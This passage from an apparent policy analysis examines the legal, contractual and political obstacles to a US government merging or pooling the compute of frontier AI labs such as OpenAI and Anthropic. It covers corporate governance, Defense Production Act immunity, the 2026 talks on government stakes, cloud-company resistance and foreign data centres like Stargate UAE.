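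OpenAI made the same promise to Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both agreements still applied in September 2026, and OpenAI had not amended the Group's charter since the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

Neither attorney general has a formal veto over a merger, but both supervise charities and can sue. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". Her review of the restructuring lasted from October 9, 2024 to October 28, 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for it. She would surely ask whether the Foundation was getting fair value for a stake worth close to $200 billion. The notice period fits within the month that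 *AI 2027* allows for its merger, but a lawsuit over a token payment to the Foundation would probably take longer.

If OpenAI's leaders wanted the merger, the Foundation's veto might matter little, because nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the Group's board. The veto matters more if the leaders oppose the merger. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation chooses the replacements, so a president who won over Microsoft and Amazon still could not use their votes to install a friendlier board.

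Delaware law also requires a majority of the voting shares to approve a merger. The Foundation and Microsoft together held about 53% of OpenAI in October 2025, though new share sales may since have taken them below half. A private company can usually collect the votes in writing on the same day, while a listed company generally has to send its shareholders a formal document at least 20 days before such a vote takes effect. A merger would therefore be easier while OpenAI is private. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when OpenAI filed for a listing in June, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

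### Whether the directors could accept a low price

Directors of any Delaware company must inform themselves properly and put the company's interests before their own. When they sell control of an ordinary company for cash, courts also expect them to seek the best price reasonably available. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more discretion because they balance the price against the company's public purpose. Only investors who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue over how the directors strike that balance. At early December's price, $2 million would buy about 16,500 Anthropic shares.

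On safety and security issues, the Group's charter requires OpenAI's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. A board convinced that the race between labs would end in disaster could therefore call a merger a safety decision and accept a price that an ordinary board could not defend. Investors would argue that selling the company is a financial decision whatever the motive. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, so a judge might have to define the term.

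In the OpenAI Charter, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September, but it isn't in the Group's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company. Directors who wanted to join a national project could cite the promise to justify joining, but the government could not use it to force them to join, and a project run by the Pentagon might not count as value-aligned.

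Shareholders who object to a cash merger can also usually ask a Delaware court to determine the fair value of their shares, which the merged company must then pay. Investors in private companies often waive this right in advance. If the merger paid only a token amount, any who had not waived it could leave the new project with a very large debt, although the merger would still go ahead.

### What Microsoft would keep

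Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have changed twice since the summer of 2025. The October 2025 deal gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). It also ended a rule that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. Under the April 2026 changes, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, as OpenAI announced, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

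A company that buys technology normally has to honor the licenses the seller has granted, so a merged lab would probably have to keep sharing OpenAI's models with Microsoft for another six years. It is less clear whether the license would cover a new model that OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers trained together, because OpenAI and Microsoft have not published the full contract. If the government merged the labs to protect their secrets from China, it would have to either trust Microsoft with those secrets or buy out Microsoft's rights.

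Microsoft would have a lot to lose if a merger moved OpenAI's work elsewhere. It took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter, it took in about $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026).

Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. A contract partner can complicate a deal like this without having a vote on it. Microsoft reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a separate $50 billion cloud agreement that it thought infringed its exclusive rights, according to Quartz (2026). All three companies wanted to keep doing business, but settling the dispute still required the April contract amendment.

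### The computing contracts

OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft and, reportedly, about $300 billion from Oracle over roughly five years. It also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, which the two companies have since enlarged.

If a buyer acquired OpenAI's shares, these contracts would normally stay with OpenAI, and the merged company would take on the payments. If OpenAI instead transferred its contracts to another lab, as the sale of compute in *AI 2027* would require, each cloud company would normally have to consent. Large contracts and loans often also let the other side terminate or demand early repayment when a customer's ownership changes. OpenAI has not published its clauses on this.

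Anthropic's obligations are clearer from its listing documents. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the companies deliver it, as Sean reports. Who had to pay would therefore depend on how the government carried out the consolidation. If it closed Anthropic's research but left the contracts in place, Anthropic would still owe the money. If it diverted the chips, Anthropic could argue that it owed nothing for capacity it never received, and the cloud companies would expect the national project to pay.

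Anthropic could lose some of its compute capacity without any government order. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that its two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March. A further $213.8 billion of commitments depend on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or include rights to terminate. Lenders who feared a forced merger might decline to finance the data centres behind these commitments, leaving the government with less compute to pool.

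Anthropic's suppliers are also among its shareholders and lenders (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). In April, Google promised up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones (Nolan 2026). Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, and $42 billion in notes at 9% interest cover rent on Broadcom's chips (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A lab that gave up its customers to work for the government would probably miss its revenue targets and still owe the debt.

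### One data centre in Texas

The campus in Abilene, Texas, shows what "taking OpenAI's compute" would involve. It was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The table shows the chain of companies as arranged in 2025.

| Role | Company | What the government would get by taking its part |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium, an energy developer | Land and a connection to the grid |
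| Builder and its investors | Crusoe, with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Buildings, power equipment and cooling, but not the main AI chips |
| Lender | JPMorgan | A right to repayment |
| Chip owner and cloud company | Oracle | Working chips and the staff who run them |
| Lab | OpenAI | A right to use the chips while it pays |

Buying OpenAI would give the government only OpenAI's rights as Oracle's customer, and seizing the buildings would not give it the chips inside, which someone else owns. The simplest course would be to order Oracle to serve a different customer, because the other companies in the chain could carry on as before.

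That works only while the payments continue. OpenAI's payments help Oracle pay its rent, and the rent helps Crusoe and its partners repay their loans. If the new customer paid late, Oracle would still owe rent, and a missed payment could eventually give the lender a claim on the buildings. A government that redirected many sites at once would need a budget for all of them from the first month.

### How the other labs compare

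Far fewer people could approve a merger at Anthropic. A single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Only one of the five classes of stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

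The same arrangement makes Anthropic hard to pressure. Its public shareholders could not force a merger that the founders opposed. In February its chief executive, who is one of the founders, refused a much smaller demand from the Pentagon.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders. Alphabet's board could transfer it without a shareholder vote, since Delaware law requires one only when a company sells substantially all its assets. But Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors could not easily justify selling the lab for a nominal price by appealing to humanity's interests. Someone would also have to divide Google's chips between the lab and the rest of the company before the lab could leave.

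xAI's participation in a merger would depend heavily on Elon Musk, who runs its parent company, SpaceX. His support could speed up a deal. But he has sued OpenAI over its restructuring, and it would be hard to persuade him to accept a merger that put OpenAI's leaders in charge.

### What a federal order can override

A valid federal order needs none of these consents. The Constitution's ban on impairing contracts applies to the states, not to Congress. In 1933 Congress cancelled clauses in private contracts that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1935. OpenAI's agreement with California also could not block an order that a federal statute authorized.

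The DPA also protects companies that break a contract to obey an order under the act. They are not liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection has no expiry date, unlike the power to issue the orders. If Oracle diverted the Abilene chips under such an order, OpenAI could not collect damages from Oracle even after winning a case against the government. A cloud company would have little reason to resist as long as the government paid.

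Courts have sometimes read the protection broadly. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 1976, holding that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests for priority as well as by formal orders.

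Government encouragement alone may not be enough. In 2022 the same court considered lawsuits over the deaths of Tyson Foods workers from Covid. Tyson argued that the government had directed it to keep its meat plants open, citing an executive order that invoked the DPA. The court found that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to. The ruling decided only whether the cases belonged in federal court, but it suggests that a lab that closed a project at the White House's urging might not be able to claim it was acting under government orders.

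The protection doesn't make the government pay a company's losses. In 1996, for example, the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for a settlement with veterans. The protection also doesn't settle how much of a breach an order caused. If the government took a fifth of Oracle's chips and Oracle cut OpenAI's supply by half, a judge would have to decide how much of the cut was necessary. Lenders could also argue that the protection doesn't stop them from calling in a loan, because that isn't a claim for damages.

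Most importantly, the DPA's immunity from damages would not make a merger valid if OpenAI's directors signed it without the Foundation's approval. The immunity also might not protect directors who negotiated the terms before any order existed, as the executives do in *AI 2027*. The president could redirect the Abilene chips by dealing with Oracle, but to merge OpenAI itself he would still need the Foundation's approval or a new act of Congress.

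## The 2026 talks on government stakes and the political power of the cloud companies

A president cannot order the consents that a merger of OpenAI needs, so he would have to negotiate for them. In June 2026, President Trump began talks with the AI companies about the government taking a minority stake in each, which would let the public share in their profits. This was a much smaller request than a merger, but a month later only OpenAI had reportedly offered a stake, of 5%.

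### From Air Force One to the White House meeting

The idea of government stakes in AI companies came from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in spring 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay a dividend to every American household. At the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a far larger government stake, through a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares.

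On June 5 Trump told reporters on Air Force One that he had spoken to all the companies and would soon meet them. The companies' leaders learned about the meeting from his remarks, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Nobody had scheduled one. A person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026) that the company had not discussed equity. Another source guessed that Trump had talked to one executive and exaggerated.

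The cabinet had not decided what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor.

OpenAI's 5% figure became public on July 2. Altman wanted every leading American lab to put that share of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's share at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. At its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $109 billion at early December's share price. Google would have to give up part of Alphabet or agree on a value for DeepMind.

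Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. A source told The Standard (*Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*) that Anthropic and the administration had still not discussed a government stake. Anthropic did support the broader aim. One of its papers had argued for capital accounts that would give people a share of AI's gains, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

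The White House brought the companies together on August 4 over a different issue, government review of their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a voluntary framework for these reviews, and that the administration does not plan to publish it. No agreement on government stakes appears to have followed by early December, though talks may have continued in private.

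### Why Intel agreed and the labs did not

Trump's model was the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel. On August 7, 2025, he called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and 15 days later the company agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake. The government paid about $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, helped by a broad rally in chip stocks.

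Intel was struggling and needed money, and the CHIPS Act gave officials a legal basis for the deal. The AI labs have no comparable grants to convert into shares. Axios reported that a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress, and NOTUS's sources also thought the legal mechanism was unclear. Even a willing lab may therefore be unable to give the government shares as quickly as Intel did.

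The Intel deal also left the company independent. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute count of about 20 companies in which the Trump administration holds shares, warrants or special "golden" shares. These holdings are evidence that the president can obtain small stakes by bargaining. But a holder of 5% or 10% can't merge a company with its rival or send the company's computers elsewhere, and the administration didn't try to do either in any of these deals.

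Some in the industry thought Altman offered the government a stake so that it would never let OpenAI fail, while investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favor. He understandably insisted that rivals contribute too, since a company that gave up 5% alone would be worse off than its competitors. But that made OpenAI's consent depend on several other companies, and the bargain in *AI 2027* has the same difficulty.

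### What the government could get by pressure

The talks involved some compulsion. For much of June, Anthropic had to keep its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models disabled worldwide under the first export controls the United States had applied to an AI model. Late that month, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, after Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the 5% as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the companies.

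This pressure worked better than the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February because the government was blocking a product instead of demanding one, and a lab loses revenue every day it cannot sell its best model. A president who wanted a merger could block releases until the companies agreed to talk. This makes the bargain in *AI 2027* somewhat more plausible than it seemed from the February dispute alone.

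The government obtained delays and a review process in 2026, but apparently no shares. Stopping a model's release also doesn't transfer any chips between companies. The president would have to deal with the cloud companies to do that, and they had little part in the reported talks and have much more bargaining power than a lab that rents its computers.

### What a pooling order would take from them

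In *AI 2027*, the president sells about three-fifths of the compute held by American companies other than OpenBrain. Three-fifths of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025 would have been about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models were using about 1.6 million. Even if DeepMind gave up all of these, including the chips that serve its paying users, Google would have to take about 400,000 more from advertising, search and cloud customers. Amazon has no lab among the leading five, so most of what it gave up would come from customers, including Anthropic.

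The scenario moves 30% of the world's AI compute. Assuming a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that share was about 4.8 million. At an assumed $2 an hour for each, the rent alone would be $84 billion a year. If the world's compute has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, renting the same 30% would now cost about $280 billion a year, roughly nine times what the Pentagon has requested for all Defense Production Act work in 2027.

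Even if the government paid this in full and on time, the cloud companies would lose customers. A bank that rents AI chips from Microsoft usually stores data there too, and might move all its business elsewhere if its AI stopped working. The DPA's protection against claims for damages would not prevent that loss.

Some of the cloud companies would lose even more as investors. At early December's share price, the stake Amazon held in Anthropic at the listing is worth between $230 billion and $320 billion, depending on how one counts the shares, and Google's is worth only slightly less. An order that closed Anthropic's research could destroy most of that value. Amazon might willingly rent chips to a national project and still fight the order to protect its stake.

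### The means of resistance

The five companies' spending plans give an idea of their weight. The figures below are the plans they had given investors by early February 2026, with Microsoft's actual spending for one quarter.

| Company | Capital spending | What it would most want to protect | What might win it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion in 2026 | Cloud customers and its Anthropic shares | A long rental contract |
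| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion in 2026 | DeepMind, search and advertising | A leading role for DeepMind |
| Meta | $115–135 billion in 2026 | Chips that choose posts and advertisements | A place for its own lab |
| Microsoft | $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 | Cloud customers and its stake in OpenAI | Rights to the project's models |
| Oracle | About $50 billion in the year to May 2026 | Rent to cover its debts | Guaranteed payment |

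If Microsoft kept up that quarter's pace, the total would be about $700 billion a year. Most of the recent growth comes from AI, though not all of the total is spent on AI chips.

#### Lawsuits

Cloud companies have stopped a government computing project before. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft the JEDI cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, and in 2022 it divided a replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A court would probably be more reluctant to halt a Defense Production Act order in an emergency than a purchase. Still, a delay of even a few months would remove much of the benefit of pooling, and these companies can afford to litigate for years.

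#### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, raised $125 million that year. Its main backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The five companies' combined capital spending exceeds $125 million every two hours, so they could spend far more on politics if they thought their data centres were at stake.

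The industry does not agree on AI policy, however. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Lobbying is also more useful against a bill than against a presidential order. It could stop Congress from funding a national project or approving a merger, but a president using a power he already has can act before the companies have persuaded anyone.

#### Shareholders and pension funds

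The five companies were together worth about $12 trillion at the end of 2025 and made up a little under a fifth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A pension fund with 30% of its money in an S&P 500 index fund would have had over 5% of its assets in them. If their shares fell by a quarter, the pension fund would lose a little more than 1% of its assets, which it could bear, but shareholders as a whole would lose about $3 trillion.

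Presidents notice market losses like that. In April 2025, share and bond prices fell sharply after Trump announced new tariffs, and he paused most of them a week later. A pooling order on generous terms might not frighten investors, and a government convinced that China was about to overtake the United States might accept the losses. But the markets would react within hours, well before any court did.

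#### The government's own reliance

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run much of their work on the same companies' clouds. The companies could hardly threaten to cut off service, because the government could respond with priority orders, and executives who defied those could go to prison. The government's reliance still protects the companies, because officials who took too many chips might disrupt their own agencies, and they would need the companies' engineers to identify which machines they could safely move.

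#### The threat to stop investing

A national project would need the cloud companies to keep building new capacity. If they expected the government to take each new data centre on poor terms, they would have little reason to finish it. The merger in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain only about as much computing power as nine months of growth would, so if a similar order halted construction for a year, the country would lose more computing power than the project gained.

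An open threat to stop building data centres would be hard to carry out. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, a joint refusal would risk an antitrust case, and many of the chips and buildings are already under contract. But investment could fall even if no company made a threat, because lenders would charge more interest on a data centre that the government might take. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, would be affected first. This fall in investment is probably the companies' strongest means of resistance, since the government can't reverse it by winning in court. The only remedy is to pay enough that owners and lenders want to keep building.

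### Why some would cooperate

A national project could be an excellent customer for a company that mainly rents out computers. Oracle depends on payments from OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal projections that Lichtenberg cites. A federal contract would be safer, as long as Congress had funded it. Amazon and Microsoft might accept similar terms if they kept some of the value of their shares in the labs.

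Government backing would also protect the companies in the project from competitors. David Sherman of io.net, a decentralized cloud network, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would amount to a government stamp of approval for one company, while other developers struggled with high prices and long waits for chips. A company offered that approval might give up a lot to get it, especially if a rival would otherwise receive it. A seat on the committee that runs the project would matter for the same reason.

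Google and Meta would be harder to persuade, because they would be handing chips to a competitor of their own labs. If the project were built around DeepMind, Google might become its strongest supporter, while Microsoft and Amazon might oppose it. The companies are therefore unlikely to resist together, and a president could try to win them over one at a time by granting or withholding the federal approvals and export licenses they need. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD have already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from China in return for such licenses. A former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives had to "play ball" or the president could cut off the money.

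### The argument over nationalization

Public hostility to AI strengthens the president's position. In a Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cited in June, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Local opposition has slowed data centre construction. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said that month that he had spent six months warning other technology executives that the government would nationalize their companies. He blamed companies that boast of replacing workers with AI when they are cutting jobs for other reasons.

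Demands for public ownership come from both left and right. Sanders's office valued the fund his bill would create at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the government to take half of the companies' equity and dismissed smaller stakes as "tip money". Trump prefers voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that these would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. Critics such as Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge object that this would make the government less willing to enforce safety rules.

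Sanders's plan would do more to enable consolidation than any stake Trump has discussed. The government would hold half the voting shares in several rival labs, with seats on their boards, and could press them to share computers or merge. (The bill would have to override the voting control of Anthropic's founders.) But Sanders wants that power to share the profits and block harmful decisions. He has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, so he is an unlikely ally for a president who wants to merge the labs to build it sooner.

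Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, makes the most radical version of the case. Ackerman, a national security journalist, regards advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few owners whom nobody should trust. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Outsiders can't tell whether such people are building something that could end humanity or exaggerating to raise money, and Ackerman thinks either is a reason to confiscate the companies. He treats this as a matter of sovereignty, would pay the owners nothing, and suggests using the DPA.

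Ackerman's plan would fail in court as he describes it, because the act's requisition power has lapsed and the Constitution requires payment. His argument about danger doesn't depend on the price, though, so a supporter could accept compensation and keep the rest of the plan. Government ownership also wouldn't by itself be a reason to combine the labs. If their work is as dangerous as he believes, stopping some of it would make more sense.

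Adam Thierer argues the opposite in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects minority stakes along with outright ownership because both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. He thinks people learn which ideas work when many firms try different ones. Officials who owned the companies would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and he thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows how badly this harms innovation and free speech. If the public needs protection or a share of the gains, he would use general regulations and broad taxes.

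David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a state-owned AI could watch citizens, rewrite history and enforce political conformity, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. This objection applies more strongly to a merger than to a government stake, since a single merged project would leave no independent American lab of similar strength.

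Thierer's case is strongest against consolidation for the sake of speed, because a merger would remove the competing research programs that have produced much of the progress so far. It is weaker against Ackerman's fear of catastrophe. Competition may produce the best product, but if one lab's mistake could kill millions of people, having more labs creates more chances for that mistake. Thierer would answer that regulation can address this risk, but Ackerman doubts that it can restrain companies that help write the rules. Ackerman cites Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He reads these thresholds as permission for smaller harms.

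## Stargate UAE, computing power abroad and foreign investors

Some of the computing power that American labs plan to use will be in other countries, where a US president has much less authority. The best-known example is Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). Foreign funds and companies also own shares in the labs. A merger or a compute pool could therefore depend partly on governments that Washington can only negotiate with.

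### An American lab in an Emirati data centre

The US and UAE governments announced the project in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. They planned a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners, and only American cloud companies and other approved providers would have access to the computers.

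Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

Stargate UAE is the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) says G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. As of November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed no working capacity. It expected the first 200 megawatts, or about 253,000 H100-equivalents, in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Those dates are uncertain because the latest satellite image was a year old and a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, had been delayed by more than a year.

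War has also changed the plans. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. People familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the first phase would continue with added protection, but that the UAE would probably spread the rest of the campus across the country and put some of it underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

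### Who could order the site to serve an American project

If the US government built its national project around OpenAI, it might not need to order any change at Stargate UAE, because OpenAI would already be the customer there. Giving the capacity to another lab would be harder. The president could use the DPA against OpenAI and Oracle, which are American companies, and perhaps make OpenAI give up its capacity, but he could not make the Emirati company G42 accept a new tenant. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the DPA's allocation provision contains no such statement. To get priority from foreign suppliers, the Pentagon relies on arrangements with friendly governments, whose companies join voluntarily.

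A US president would have to ask the UAE government to give the order. It might answer quickly, since one official controls the company and the UAE wants more chips.

A secret project would have little reason to train its best model at Stargate UAE, on a foreign company's machines and within range of Iranian missiles. The site could still help indirectly if OpenAI served ordinary customers from Abu Dhabi, freeing some of its chips in the United States for the project.

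### How much American compute is abroad

No source directly gives the foreign share of American-controlled AI compute, but location and ownership data allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, which leaves about 10% for everywhere else. Europe has about half of this remainder. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes a European share of about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

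American companies run much of this foreign capacity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%.

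The table applies that 56% to all AI compute outside the United States and China. It assumes that American companies run all the AI compute in the United States and none in China.

| Region | Share of world AI compute | Part that American companies may run | Large sites planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | 75% | Most of Stargate |
| China | About 15% | None | Not counted |
| Europe | About 5% | 3% | 1 gigawatt in France |
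| The Gulf, the rest of Asia and elsewhere | About 5% | 3% | 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3 in South Korea and 1 in India |

On these assumptions, about 7% of American-controlled AI compute is abroad. If American companies used all the capacity outside the United States and China, the figure would be about 12%.

A broader measure gives a much higher number. Richardson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 54% of the world's large data-centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the rest, they calculate that the US government has some legal claim over about 76% of the total. The part abroad would be 22% of world capacity, or 29% of the capacity under a US claim. The estimate includes computers for email, storage and other ordinary business, so it is better treated as an upper limit for AI. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify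 an operator for 36% of the investment.

Europe's share is falling, and the Gulf is the region most likely to raise the foreign total. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans more than 6 gigawatts and says the war has not delayed it, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. Ignoring the war's effects, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a typical large data centre takes 22 months to build in the UAE, two months less than in the United States. In their model, a six-month delay with higher building and insurance costs would make an Emirati site slightly less valuable than an American one, and a year's delay with even higher costs would make it nearly 8% less valuable.

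These sites are large compared with today's data centres, but the world's total compute is growing fast. At full size, Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same capacity will be only about 1% of the world total by January 2028.

### What Washington can do from a distance

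Washington's best means of pressure abroad is its control over new chips. The UAE needs an American licence to import the most advanced ones, and Epoch AI cites reports that G42 or Oracle may buy 100,000 a year. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would use roughly one year's allowance. G42 will need more licences to expand the site and replace ageing chips, so a president could offer faster approval in exchange for access, or withhold approval.

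Officials can also attach conditions to a sale. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on selling certain chips to China requires buyers to screen remote users. Exporters must have an outside laboratory test every shipment and must list remote users from China and several other countries.

The government can reach some foreign sites through their American owners, but it may need clear authority from Congress. Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant did not extend to data abroad. In 2018 Congress changed the law to require American providers to produce data they control, wherever they keep it. An order for Microsoft to devote its chips in Ireland to a national project would face the same objection, which Congress could again remove by changing the law.

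#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest export rule extends this control to advanced chips that Chinese companies had been renting in other countries because they could not import them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop these rentals from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, and the public can comment until January.

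According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS calculates computing power by multiplying each chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, then adding the results. The limit is 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. Stargate UAE's first phase would have the equivalent of more than 300 times as many H100s.

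A data centre can't avoid the limit by splitting work across linked sites. The rule also covers later changes of use, so chips that left the United States lawfully may need a new licence if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, to get a licence.

The bureau had already applied a similar principle to sales. In guidance from May, it confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence even when it operates in another country (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

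These rules restrict whom a data centre may serve but can't compel it to serve anyone. A president could try to use them against frontier labs outside the national project by requiring a licence to rent chips to them. The 2018 export-control law exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a lab would have less chance of stopping him than under the DPA. But the law was meant to keep technology from adversaries, and American companies could still bring constitutional claims if he used it against them. Even if he won, the project would get the chips only if their owners agreed to rent them to it.

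### What the host country can do

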